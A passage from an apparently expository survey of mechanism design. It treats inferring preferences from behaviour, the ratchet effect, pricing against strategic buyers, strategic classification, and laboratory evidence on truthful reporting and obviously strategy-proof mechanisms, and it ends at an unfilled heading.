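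Tastes are hard to separate from beliefs. In the immediate-acceptance example, suppose the families believed they had a 60% chance of getting into A when the real chance was 30%. A family that listed B first would then have revealed that B was worth at least 60% as much as A, and an analyst who assumed accurate beliefs would understate how much they liked B. Adam Kapor and colleagues dealt with this in New Haven by asking families what chances they thought they had. Che and colleagues report that many of these beliefs were systematically wrong and that the resulting choices left families considerably worse off. Using the survey to separate beliefs from tastes still requires assuming that families choose well given what they believe, so an analyst would mistake a careless choice for a sign of taste.

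Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, tries to infer an agent's rewards from a series of its decisions. When people plan ahead, many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose someone discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 per day, and we add a reward of 10 for reaching a certain café today and a penalty of 12.50 tomorrow, whatever they do then. The two cancel because 0.8 × 12.50 = 10, so the person's behaviour does not change and the analyst cannot tell whether the reward and penalty exist.

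A second person with the same rewards but less patience can help. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same pair of rewards would be worth 10 − 6.25 = 3.75, and that person would visit the café more often. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give the exact condition under which two such agents reveal their shared rewards up to a constant. For every action, the analyst writes down the probability of moving from each situation to each other one, discounted by each agent's patience. If there are S situations, the resulting equations must have rank 2S − 1, which leaves only one degree of freedom.

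Some rewards stay hidden however many agents the analyst observes. If people enjoy sunshine but cannot affect the weather, their enjoyment never changes their decisions. A designer may not need to know about this enjoyment, because it will not affect decisions under a new rule either. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that rewards recovered from two agents can be enough to predict the best behaviour in a new environment, even when the true rewards remain unknown.

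Hidden actions add another ambiguity. In Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation, the government sees a firm's cost, which equals its inefficiency minus its effort. Suppose a firm on a fixed-price contract reports a cost of 1. Its manager works until one more unit of effort costs them 1, which is what it saves. If effort e costs the manager e²/2, they choose an effort of 1, so the firm's inefficiency is 2. If effort costs them e², they choose an effort of 0.5, so the firm's inefficiency is 1.5. More observations under the same contract would not distinguish between these explanations.

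A different contract would tell the two managers apart. If the government repaid a quarter of the firm's cost, the first manager would cut effort to 0.75 and the second to 0.375, so the observed cost would be 1.25 for the first and 1.125 for the second. The government has to impose the change, because firms that choose their own contracts already differ in efficiency. No change of contract helps if the action leaves no trace, as when the house-sitter reads the diary.

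### Adjusting the rules by watching play

In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026) use Afriat's inequalities to adjust the mechanism's rules directly, without first estimating preferences. The designer receives no reports and observes only what agents do under each rule it tries, not their utilities.

In one of their examples, a regulator charges four communication firms for using shared radio spectrum. The firms interfere with one another's signals, and the regulator wants the charge that leads to the highest total utility. The charge consists of a base rate and a surcharge that grows with total use. The procedure has five steps:

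1. The regulator announces a charge.
2. It imposes T different limits on the firms' transmissions, one at a time, and records how they play under each. For each firm, let gₜ(μₛ) be the average amount by which its play under limit s would exceed limit t.
3. It looks for numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 for each firm, and the smallest r ≥ 0, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ[gₜ(μₛ) + r] for every pair of limits. This smallest r is the Pareto gap.
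4. It nudges both parts of the charge up or down at random, measures the gap there and at the opposite nudge, and moves the charge in the direction that reduces the gap.
5. It adds a small random disturbance, which shrinks over time and keeps the search from settling too early on a charge that is only locally best. It then repeats the procedure.

When r = 0, the inequalities in step 3 are Afriat's, with the excess over a limit replacing the extra cost of a bundle. A positive r works like the allowance for wasted budget. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that the gap is zero exactly when there are concave utility functions for which the observed play maximizes total utility under every limit. They also prove that the charge converges to the one with the smallest gap as the numbers of steps and observations per step grow. The proof assumes smooth, concave utilities that rise with the agent's own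 action, and limits that the designer controls.

They are wrong to conclude that a gap of zero shows the rule to be socially optimal, because the utilities that fit the play need not be the agents' own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a fishing boat on a small lake, and each trip earns its owner 3 but costs the other 4 in lost catch. Both go out as often as the limit allows, and each loses 1 per trip. Two people who enjoy fishing and do each other no harm would produce the same record, and for them fishing up to the limit would be best. The gap is therefore zero, and the procedure would accept a rule that leaves both Ana and Ben worse off than if neither fished. A positive gap is more informative, because if every rule leaves one, then no concave utilities, including the agents' own, make the play optimal under any rule.

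In the simulated spectrum market, where the researchers knew the firms' utilities, the gap fell over 1,000 steps while total utility rose. In a second simulation, with three firms polluting a river, the gap reached zero in fewer than 30 steps in each of 200 runs. The first result is better evidence that the method helps, because it includes total utility as well as the gap.

The procedure can run even if the agents are not in exact equilibrium. The simulated spectrum firms were not, as they chose better actions only more often than worse ones. Agents will take part willingly if each has an action, such as not transmitting, that gives the same payoff as staying out, whatever the rule and whatever the others do. When the regulator has only a small sample of play, a more cautious version minimises the worst-case gap over all patterns of play within a chosen distance of the sample. Its guarantee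 holds only if the true pattern lies within that distance, which the regulator cannot check.

The convergence proof also requires agents to respond to each rule as if it were the only one they would ever face. If firms considered how their play today would change tomorrow's charge, the gap would depend on the history of play, and Snow and Krishnamurthy note that their theorem would no longer apply. With 10 limits, each step requires 20 rounds of play, so 1,000 steps take 20,000 rounds, which would give real firms plenty of time to notice that the regulator was learning from them.

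## Behaviour that changes because it is being studied

If a designer infers people's preferences from their behaviour and uses those inferences to set the terms they face, each purchase or day's output works as a report that people can falsify. The best-known result is the ratchet effect, in which people buy or produce less now because doing more would bring harsher terms later.

### A buyer who refuses a good price

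Suppose a shop offers Ana the same service this year and next year. The service is worth either 10 or 4 a year to her, and only she knows which. If she buys it this year, the shop concludes that her value is 10 and charges 10 next year. If she refuses, it concludes that her value is 4 and charges 4.

Suppose her value is 10 and the first price is p. If she buys, she gains 10 − p this year and nothing next year. If she refuses, she gains nothing this year and 6 next year. If she cares equally about both years, she buys only if p is at most 4. She would turn down a price of 5, and with it a gain of 5, to get the gain of 6 later. If she multiplies next year's gains by a discount factor d, she buys only if

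p ≤ 10 − 6d

With d = ½ the limit is 7. With d = 1 the shop learns almost nothing, because a buyer with a value of 4 also accepts any price below 4.

The shop can remove her motive to refuse by announcing a price of 10 for both years, whatever she does. Refusing then no longer lowers next year's price, so she buys whenever the service is worth the price to her.

Suppose both values are equally likely and the shop discounts next year as Ana does. The fixed price earns 5 + 5d on average. A shop that is free to reprice does best with a first price of 10 − 6d, which earns 5 + 4d, or d less than the fixed price. But the promise of a fixed price is hard to keep, because after the first year the shop knows that anyone who refused has a value of 4, and it would like to sell to them at 4.

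Repricing can earn more than a fixed price if the shop is more patient than Ana. If the shop does not discount future earnings, repricing earns 12 − 3d and the fixed price earns 10, so repricing is better when d is below ⅔.

A regulator who can commit does best to repeat the one-year contract if the firm's inefficiency never changes. Laffont and Tirole show that a two-year plan gives the firm the same incentives as a one-year lottery that awards the first year's contract with probability 1/(1 + d) and the second year's with probability d/(1 + d). The average of the two contracts does at least as well as the lottery, so the regulator gains nothing by varying the terms from year to year.

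### Factories that hide their productivity

Managers in centrally planned economies knew the ratchet effect well, because planners raised the targets of factories that performed strongly. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who pays a bonus per unit of output, minus a fixed charge, and can revise both after a year.

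For example, suppose y units cost an unproductive factory y²/2 and a productive one y²/4, and the two kinds are equally likely. Each unit of output is worth 20 to society, and each unit of money paid to the factory costs society an extra 1. With only one year, the best bonus would be 8.57 per unit.

In the second year, a planner who is sure that the factory is unproductive offers a bonus of 10 and a charge of 50. An unproductive factory breaks even on these terms, but a productive one gains 50. A planner who is sure that the factory is productive charges 100, which leaves it no gain. To pass as unproductive, a productive factory must halve its first-year output, which costs it 18.4 at a bonus of 8.57.

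If d is 0.4, the later gain is worth 20 today, so the productive factory hides its type. The planner can prevent this by raising the first-year bonus to 8.94, which makes hiding cost 20. This lowers first-year welfare by only 0.2, and knowing the factory's type raises second-year welfare by 21 on average. For this reason, Freixas and colleagues find that planners should generally expect to offer more than the best one-year bonus. But if d is 0.9, the bonus would have to be 13.4, and the planner does better by letting the factory hide.

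### Why regulators cannot separate every firm

Laffont and Tirole studied the same problem in their model of regulation, in which a firm's cost is its inefficiency minus its effort. In the earlier example, where the inefficiency is 2 or 2.25, an efficient firm that passes as inefficient in the first year gains 0.219 in the second, so the regulator must add 0.219d to the efficient firm's first-year fee to deter this.

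Before the fee increase, the inefficient firm would have lost 0.125 by taking the efficient firm's contract. With the higher fee, if d is above 0.57, it can take that contract at a profit and quit before the second year. The regulator then has to change the effort it asks for or give up on telling the firms apart.

If inefficiency can take any value in a range, no first-year scheme can separate all the firms. Let g be the rate at which a firm's first-year payoff changes as it imitates a slightly less efficient firm. Each unit of pretended inefficiency also saves the firm one unit of effort in the second year, and that saving is worth d today. Imitating a less efficient firm is therefore unprofitable only if g + d ≤ 0. A firm can also imitate a slightly more efficient one and then quit, which is unprofitable only if g ≥ 0. Both conditions cannot hold when d is positive.

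The proof assumes that the regulator can't promise to ignore what it learns. Laffont and Tirole defend this assumption by noting that one government can't bind the next. Private employers face similar distrust. Laffont and Tirole cite the psychologists Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn, who reported that workers paid by the piece expected management to cut the rate if they produced much more than the standard.

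Patience makes the problem worse. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, study what happens as a firm and a worker, who may stay together indefinitely under short-term contracts, both become very patient. If the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers a single contract and never learns the worker's type. If the worker is likely to be productive, the firm dismisses the unproductive type at the start.

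Even without private information about ability, workers may have a reason to hold back. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, neither the worker nor the employer knows how hard the job is. A worker who secretly shirks makes the job look hard, which improves the worker's later contract terms.

A principal who deals with many agents has some reason to treat them fairly even without a binding promise. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows that if the principal exploits one agent who has revealed their type, all later agents will stop revealing theirs. Fear of losing that information can restrain the principal, which makes each agent more willing to reveal their type.

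### Sellers that learn from the same buyer

Online advertising raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Publishers sell advertising space in automated auctions, and many of these have only one bidder, so the publisher's income from those auctions depends on the minimum price. The same advertiser may come back thousands of times a day, which gives the publisher plenty of data to learn from.

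An ordinary learning algorithm tries to minimise regret, the gap between its revenue and that of the best fixed price in hindsight. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that a buyer can make this measure misleading. If a buyer with a value of 10 refuses every price above 1, the algorithm will learn to charge about 1, and its regret will be small because 1 was the best price against that behaviour. They therefore measure strategic regret, the revenue lost compared with offering the best fixed price to a truthful buyer.

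A seller who learns a buyer's value quickly can be badly misled by a single lie. Suppose the seller knows that the value is between 0 and 10 and searches for it by halving the range. If a buyer with a value of 10 refuses the first price of 5, every later price will be below 5. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) concludes that sellers should search more cautiously.

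Amin and colleagues propose a cautious pricing rule for a buyer whose value is between 0 and 1 and never changes. The price starts at 1, falls by a small percentage after each refusal and never rises. Once the buyer starts buying, she has no reason to stop, so her only decision is how long to wait. With a million rounds and a buyer's discount factor of 0.9 per round, the seller should cut the price by 0.1% each time. The seller's strategic regret is then at most about 40,000, or 4% of the highest possible revenue.

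When a buyer's value varies, the seller alternates between testing prices and using the best one found. Longer tests give better estimates and make lying cost more, because a liar must give up good purchases throughout the test. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains that random test prices help because a lie costs the buyer little only when the price is close to the buyer's value. With 1,000 test prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 50 fall within 0.025 of that value. A buyer who lies 100 times must therefore lose at least 0.025 on each of about 50 lies.

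### Why the buyer must be less patient than the seller

These methods work only if the buyer cares less about the future than the seller does. Let T_γ be the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all T rounds. With a factor of 0.99 per round, T_γ stays below 100 however many rounds there are. Amin and colleagues prove that any pricing algorithm has a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. If the buyer does not discount, T_γ equals T, so the seller loses on average at least a twelfth of the highest possible value per round, no matter how long it learns.

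Their proof reduces the repeated sale to a one-off sale. For each possible value, it averages the buyer's purchases and payments over the rounds, weighted by the buyer's discount factors. The seller could offer these averages as lotteries in a one-off sale. No buyer would prefer the lottery meant for another value, since they could have had the same outcome in the repeated sale by acting as if they had that value. The seller therefore earns no more per discounted round from the repeated sale than from a one-off sale in which a buyer of unknown value reports it truthfully. In every such one-off sale, the seller earns well below the full value from some buyers.

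### When people change what the designer measures

Designers may also base a person's terms on characteristics that the person can change. Suppose a shop adds 2 to the price for each point on a customer's spending score, and lowering the score by m points takes effort that the customer values at m²/2. Every customer lowers the score by 2 points and pays 4 less. The shop can correct for this by adding 4 to everyone's price.

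The correction doesn't recover the effort, which lowers each customer's payoff by 2 and may drive some of them away. It also works only if everyone finds the score equally easy to change. If some customers find it easier, they lower their scores further and pay less than others with the same true score.

Another possible defence is to hide the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a stream of applicants, such as students or borrowers. Each applicant can alter their features in a limited number of ways. If the current rule is secret, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students do when they study earlier admission cutoffs.

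Secrecy makes the decision-maker learn more slowly. When applicants know the rule, those who can't get accepted are usually assumed to leave their features alone, so the decision-maker sees their true features. If the rule is secret, these applicants may change their features without benefit, and the decision-maker can't tell what they started with. Shao and colleagues show that the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of k, the number of starting points that can lead to the same final features. In other cases the factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how well applicants remember old rules. These results apply when the decision-maker doesn't randomise and some rule would have made no mistakes.

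### Learning when almost everything is hidden

Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, repeat Myerson's model of hidden types and hidden actions for T rounds with one agent, who has a new type in each round. The designer sees only the report, the outcome and the designer's own reward, and does not know the reward functions, the probabilities of the types, the agent's discount factor or the number of rounds. The agent knows all of these and the designer's algorithm.

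The first step is to delay the use of each report. If a report can't affect the mechanism for the next ℓ rounds, the agent can gain from a lie only after that. Let rewards lie between −B and B, and let γ be the agent's discount factor. The future gain from any lie is then at most

2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.10 for a delay of 50 rounds and 0.0005 for a delay of 100, so the agent behaves almost as if each round were the last. The same limit applies to hidden actions. The designer creates the delay by repeating the current mechanism or running a dummy one that ignores the reports. The delay grows slowly with the number of rounds, so it eventually becomes long enough for any γ below 1.

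The second step is to learn what the agent wants. A type that values three decisions at 6, 3 and 0 makes the same choices between lotteries as one that values them at 12, 6 and 0, or at 106, 103 and 100. The designer therefore needs only the direction of each type's rewards, which with three decisions is a point on a circle.

To find these points, the designer offers lotteries that give the three decisions nearly equal chances, each tilted slightly towards a different direction. The agent prefers the lottery whose tilt is closest to their own direction. To test a sector of the circle of width δ centred on α, the designer offers tilts towards α − δ, α and α + δ. A short-sighted agent picks the middle one only if their direction lies in the sector. If the agent never picks it over many rounds, the sector is almost certainly empty. Otherwise the designer cuts the sector in half and tests both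 halves. Halving a semicircle twenty times gives sectors less than 0.0002 degrees wide.

A report of "type 2" in these tests means only that the agent chose the second lottery. The designer learns the set of directions but not which type has which, and does not need to know. With more than three decisions, each direction consists of several angles. The algorithm finds one angle at a time and then groups the angles that belong to the same direction.

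The directions determine which mechanisms are truthful. In the third step, the designer keeps only mechanisms that would be truthful by a small margin under every set of directions that fits the estimates. From these, the designer repeatedly chooses the one with the highest possible reward given the data so far and uses the results to improve the estimate.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average regret over T rounds is at most C√T(log T)³, compared with the best mechanism for a designer who knows everything and faces a short-sighted agent. Ignoring the logarithms, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and so halves the bound per round. C does not depend on T, but it grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Even if C were 1, the bound would be larger than T until T reached about 25 million. The theorem shows that learning is possible in principle, but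 it gives no useful guarantee for a relationship of a few thousand rounds.

Several assumptions carry the result:

- The agent discounts the future and the designer does not. The lower bound that Amin and colleagues proved shows why some assumption of this kind is necessary.
- The designer commits to the algorithm, including the delay. A designer who could use each report at once would be in the shop's position with Ana.
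- The lists of types, decisions and actions are finite, and each round's type comes independently from the same distribution.
- Each type has one clearly best action after every decision, so a nearly short-sighted agent takes exactly that action.
- No type is indifferent between all the decisions, no two types have the same or opposite directions, and some mechanism makes honesty optimal by a clear margin.

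### Truthful answers to simple comparisons

People often can't state their costs but can say which of two options they prefer. This may be true of households that a grid operator wants to use less heating at certain hours. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask each household to compare K pairs of options, estimate its costs from the answers and apply the pivot mechanism to the estimates.

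They assume that honest answers are partly random. If option a costs a household x less than option b, the household says it prefers a with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 73% when x is 1 and 88% when x is 2. They also assume that costs are a weighted sum of known features, so the planner only has to estimate the weights and chooses the questions that reveal most about them.

In a VCG mechanism, a household cannot gain by lying if the planner uses exact costs. If the planner uses estimates, a lie can help only by correcting an error in the estimate of that household's costs. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from any pattern of false answers is at most on the order of 1/√K, where K is the number of questions, whatever the other households say. Asking four times as many questions halves this bound. If the planner alternates between asking and allocating over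 T rounds, the total gain grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

They tested the one-shot version on simulated households with cost weights between 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows the largest gain, after 1,000 questions, that one household made in any run by answering as if its weights were different.

| Change in the household's apparent weights | Paid its estimated cost | VCG payment |
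|---|---|---|
| 0.2 lower | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 lower | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 higher | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 higher | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The simulated households answered exactly as the model assumes, but real ones may not. The planner must know how random each household's answers are. If a household's answers depend only half as strongly on cost as the planner believes, the planner will estimate its costs at half their true level and may pay it too little.

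### The cost of imitating someone else

Lying about a preference may be much harder when people have to act it out than when they only have to tick a box. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who offers travellers a subsidy for cycling. The regulator infers each traveller's profile from past trips and offers more to those who are harder to persuade. A keen cyclist could pretend to prefer driving, but only by making unwanted car trips.

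They split the effect of imitation into a gain from better subsidies and a cost from worse choices. Let R be the difference in expected utility between the highest and lowest subsidies, and let D measure how different the cyclist's choices and the imitated profile's choices look on a single trip. The gain on trip t is at most

R√((t − 1)D/2)

By trip t, the regulator has seen only t − 1 trips, which limits how far it can have been misled. If imitation costs at least M per trip, it can't be worthwhile on any trip before 1 + (2/D)(M/R)². This threshold comes later when the profiles are harder to tell apart, so a regulator that learns slowly is also harder to fool.

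*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about an agent who can pay to inflate a performance measure. Some noise in the measure can help, because if it is too precise, the agent inflates it so much that the principal may learn less. Unlike the secrecy that Shao and colleagues studied, this noise affects what the principal sees, and people still know the rule.

Araldo and colleagues simulated their policy with data on travel choices in London and found that travellers who imitated a different profile lost more than they gained. But when the simulated regulator accepted whatever profile a traveller declared, travellers gained by lying.

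Suppose a traveller values cycling at 1 more than driving and cycles 73% of the time without a subsidy. She imitates someone who is indifferent and cycles half the time. If the regulator sets a subsidy of 0 for her true profile and 0.44 for the one she imitates, the theorem rules out a gain from imitation only for the first seven trips. After the regulator settles on the wrong profile, she gains an average of 0.88 per trip relative to driving, compared with 0.73 if she is honest.

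Araldo and colleagues also assume that a traveller who imitates a profile keeps to it on every trip. They argue that people rarely plan anything more elaborate. But the theorem doesn't cover a traveller who drives for a month to establish a false record and then cycles as much as she likes while the regulator slowly corrects its estimate.

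## Whether people report truthfully when it is their best strategy

The buyers and travellers in the previous section lied because lying could benefit them. People also misreport when lying cannot benefit them, which is a problem for any designer who treats reports as true preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), which studies matching markets with language-model participants, points out that strategy-proofness does not ensure that participants recognise, trust or follow the truthful strategy.

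### Bids above value

In a real auction, nobody else knows what the object is worth to a bidder, so nobody can tell whether a bid is truthful. Experimenters avoid this problem by auctioning a virtual prize. They assign each subject a dollar value for the prize and pay the winner that value minus the price.

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, compared sealed second-price auctions with ascending auctions, in which the price rises until one bidder is left. The two are equivalent in theory, because choosing when to quit is like choosing a bid, and the winner pays the price at which the last rival quit. Shengwu Li (2024) reports in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that the price equalled the second-highest value in 76% of the ascending auctions but in at most 20% of the sealed ones. The gap remained after thirty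 rounds of practice. Only two groups played each format, but many later experiments have found the same pattern.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran sealed second-price auctions with students whose values were spread evenly between $0 and $28.30.

| Bid | 5 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Below value | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Within 5 cents of value | 27.0% | 32.5% |
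| Above value | 67.2% | 57.9% |

The average bid was a little over a dollar above the bidder's value, whether that value was high or low. Only 2 of the 21 students bid exactly their value throughout the last five rounds. Yet the students did respond to the rules. When the winner paid their own bid, about 90% of bids were below value. When the winner paid the third-highest bid, which makes overbidding profitable, at least 84% were above value.

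Overbidding costs little on average. Suppose a student with a value of $20 bids $21 against four truthful rivals. The extra dollar matters only if the highest rival bid falls between $20 and $21, which happens about 5% of the time. The average loss is then 50 cents, so the mistake costs about 3 cents a round. In the experiment, winners lost money a quarter of the time, but any one bidder in a group of five lost money in only 5% of rounds. Kagel and Levin think this feedback is too weak to teach people to stop overbidding.

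### Rankings that cannot be right

A central programme matches American medical graduates with hospital jobs, using ranked lists from both sides. Li reports that an applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false list, and the programme advises honest ranking. Even so, 17% of applicants told Alex Rees-Jones in a survey that they had submitted an untruthful list. Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek then ran an experiment with the same algorithm on students who had recently been through the match. The students were paid according to how well they did, and 23% submitted untruthful lists. The experiment is better evidence than the survey because it doesn't depend on what applicants remember or on what they mean by a truthful list.

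Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found mistakes that an observer can spot without knowing anyone's tastes. In the Israeli match for graduate psychology degrees, applicants can rank the same programme twice, with and without a scholarship. Some ranked the version without the scholarship first, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found the same behaviour among applicants to Hungarian undergraduate degrees. We can't tell from the lists alone how much these applicants lost, since the order makes no difference to someone who had no chance of the scholarship.

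Some false reports are not mistakes. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), pairs of laboratory subjects play workers who report whether they are experts or beginners. Both workers in a pair told the truth only 28.3% of the time. But the mechanisms tested have a second equilibrium, better for the workers, in which beginners claim to be experts, so a beginner who lies may have understood the game perfectly well.

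### Lies that cost nothing

A strategy-proof mechanism can also have untruthful equilibria, as when Ben bids 20 for the painting and Ana bids zero. Ana loses nothing by bidding low as long as Ben keeps his high bid, so she has no incentive to switch to a truthful one.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), by Timothy Cason and colleagues, compared two strategy-proof mechanisms, one with many equilibria and one with a single equilibrium. According to the summary in Bochet and Tumennasan's *Prevalence of Truthtelling and Implementation* (2016), subjects got stuck in bad equilibria when these existed, and played the dominant strategy barely half the time. They played it much more often in the mechanism without bad equilibria. Subjects seem to learn to report truthfully partly by trial and error, which corrects only the lies that lower their payoff.

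Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) propose a stricter standard than strategy-proofness, called secure implementation, under which every Nash equilibrium must also lead to the right outcome. They cite experiments with the pivot mechanism by Attiyeh and colleagues and by Kawagoe and Mori, in which very few subjects revealed their true values. Most familiar strategy-proof rules fail this standard. For example, when a group divides a fixed amount of something and each member has an ideal share, the only rules that pass serve people in order of priority.

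Bochet and Tumennasan argue that letting people talk to one another can help them report truthfully. They assume that nobody is indifferent between outcomes and that nobody can change another person's outcome without changing their own. Under these assumptions, whenever false reports lead to the wrong outcome, some group would all gain by switching to the truth together. The result doesn't cover the second-price auction, because a losing bidder can raise the price the winner pays without changing their own outcome.

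### When honesty is obvious

The proof that truthful bidding is best in a sealed second-price auction compares bids separately for each possible highest competing bid. If Ana, who values the painting at 10, doesn't make that comparison, she may notice only that a bid of 11 could win at a price of 3 and that a bid of 10 could lose.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this difficulty into a definition. Take a strategy S, an alternative S′, and any point at which the two first call for different actions. S is obviously dominant if, for every such alternative and point,

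worst possible payoff from S ≥ best possible payoff from S′

Here "possible" covers everything the agent doesn't know at that point, including other people's types, their behavior and chance. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every type of every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

The ascending auction meets this standard. When the price is 6, Ana gets zero by quitting and at least zero by staying until the price reaches 10. When the price is 11, quitting gives her zero and staying can only lose her money. The sealed auction fails because bidding 11 could gain her 7, while bidding 10 might gain her nothing.

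Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when people who can't reason case by case can see that it is dominant. Such people know what each action could lead to, but not how the results of two actions compare in the same circumstances. They can't tell a second-price auction, where truthful bidding is the best strategy, from a third-price auction, where it isn't, because in both a bidder who bids 10 either gets the painting for at most 10 or gets nothing.

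He also proves that a designer can make a rule obviously strategy-proof exactly when they can carry it out using only promises that each agent could catch them breaking. If Ana suspects that the seller will slip in a fake bid just below hers, she should bid less than 10 in a sealed auction. In an ascending auction, a fake rival might also push up the price, but her best strategy is still to stay until it reaches 10.

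### Li's experiment

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of the sealed second-price auction and half played the ascending version. The same groups then played ten rounds in which the price included a random extra charge of up to $3, so that nobody could rely on past experience with the format.

Finally, each group shared out four cash prizes ten times. In the list version, everyone ranked the prizes, and a computer assigned them to people in order of priority. In the turn-taking version, each person picked from the prizes that were left. The instructions gave no advice on how to play.

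| | Sealed bids or lists | Ascending price or turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average price error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Same with extra charge, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Same with extra charge, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize games without the truthful outcome | 36% | 7% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. These errors are large relative to the average profit of a truthful winner, which would have been only about $4.

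Li later asked 404 new subjects to play the prize game once, for stakes twelve times as high. The outcome differed from the truthful one in 40% of games in the list version and 8% in the turn-taking version. Mistakes therefore persisted at higher stakes, and subjects who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

### Telling the explanations apart

Misunderstanding is the best explanation for overbidding. Kagel and Levin considered two other explanations. If bidders wanted to make rivals pay more, those with low values would have overbid the most, because they run little risk of winning. But bidders overbid by about the same amount at every value. If bidders simply enjoyed winning, they would also have kept overbidding in ascending auctions, but they soon stopped.

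Andreoni, Che and Kim (2006), however, varied what bidders knew about their rivals' values and found evidence of spite in second-price auctions. The two findings are compatible because Ben can safely bid 9.50 to raise Ana's price only if he knows that her value is 10, and the students in Kagel and Levin's auctions did not know their rivals' values.

Distrust of the designer cannot explain overbidding either, since a bidder who feared a fake second-highest bid would bid below their value. Distrust could explain some false rankings, though. Before economists redesigned the medical match, its organisers wrongly told students that honest ranking was best. Google also wrongly claimed that its early advertising auctions were strategy-proof. Li believes both were honest mistakes, but they give participants a reason to be sceptical.

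People may care about disappointment as well as the place they get. Suppose a student values school A at 10 and school B at 8, has a one-in-five chance at A, and is sure of B. If missing A after listing it first would feel like losing 1, then listing A first is worth ⅕ × 10 + ⅘ × 7 = 7.6 on average, and listing B first is worth 8. She therefore misreports even though she understands the rules. Dreyfuss and colleagues, and Meisner and von Wangenheim, argue that such loss aversion may explain the results of Li's prize game. It could also explain the Israeli lists, since an applicant who never asks for a scholarship first cannot be disappointed at not getting it.

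The prize game can't settle this, because taking turns removes the need to reason case by case, the need to trust the computer and the risk of disappointment all at once.

### What the stronger requirement rules out

Few mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof. The ascending auction is the only one that sells a single object efficiently and charges only the winner. More generally, when each agent either wins or loses, the mechanism must give each agent a choice between a sure thing and an offer that only gets worse. The US government bought back broadcast rights in this way, lowering its offer to each television station until the station quit or sold. Most stations could not check the government's algorithm but could still see their best strategy.

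Some useful rules, such as top trading cycles, have no obviously strategy-proof version. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each own a house, and each would prefer either of the other two houses to their own. Under top trading cycles, people swap houses when they form a circle in which each person most wants the next person's house, and honesty is a dominant strategy.

Suppose Ana has to reveal her preference first, and she likes Ben's house best and Carla's second. If she says so, Ben and Carla may want each other's houses, and she will keep her own. If she asks for Carla's house instead, Carla may want hers, and they will swap. The best result of lying is better for her than the worst result of honesty. Ben and Carla would have the same problem if they went first, so an obviously strategy-proof mechanism cannot start with any of them. Li also cites a proof that, for some school priorities, no obviously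 strategy-proof mechanism gives the same results as deferred acceptance.

When several objects are for sale, the designer may have to give up some value to make a mechanism obviously strategy-proof. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (2018) notes that a well-known family of obviously strategy-proof auctions performs poorly on several problems compared with ordinary strategy-proof mechanisms. But Li points out that if the objects are substitutes and the bidders' types are independent, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can always achieve at least half of the highest possible expected value. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) builds better mechanisms by choosing at random among auctions that offer each bidder a basic bundle and the chance to win a larger one.

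Obvious dominance can also be too weak a requirement. If White can force a win from a chess position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, but it is still hard to find. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan therefore ask for mechanisms in which people need to plan only one step ahead. The ascending auction meets this requirement too, because at each price Ana only has to decide whether to stay for one more step.

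### Large markets

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, relax strategy-proofness instead. Roughly, they require that an agent's largest expected gain from lying shrink to zero as the number of participants grows, if the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution in which every report is possible. The uniform-price auction meets this condition, but immediate acceptance does not, because trying for a popular school can make a student miss out on her second choice however many students there are.

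This gives designers more mechanisms to choose from, but it doesn't make the truthful strategy easier to find. Participants must also realise that they are too small to matter. The laboratory evidence suggests many people would miss this, since they overbid even when no lie can help them.

### Explaining the rules better

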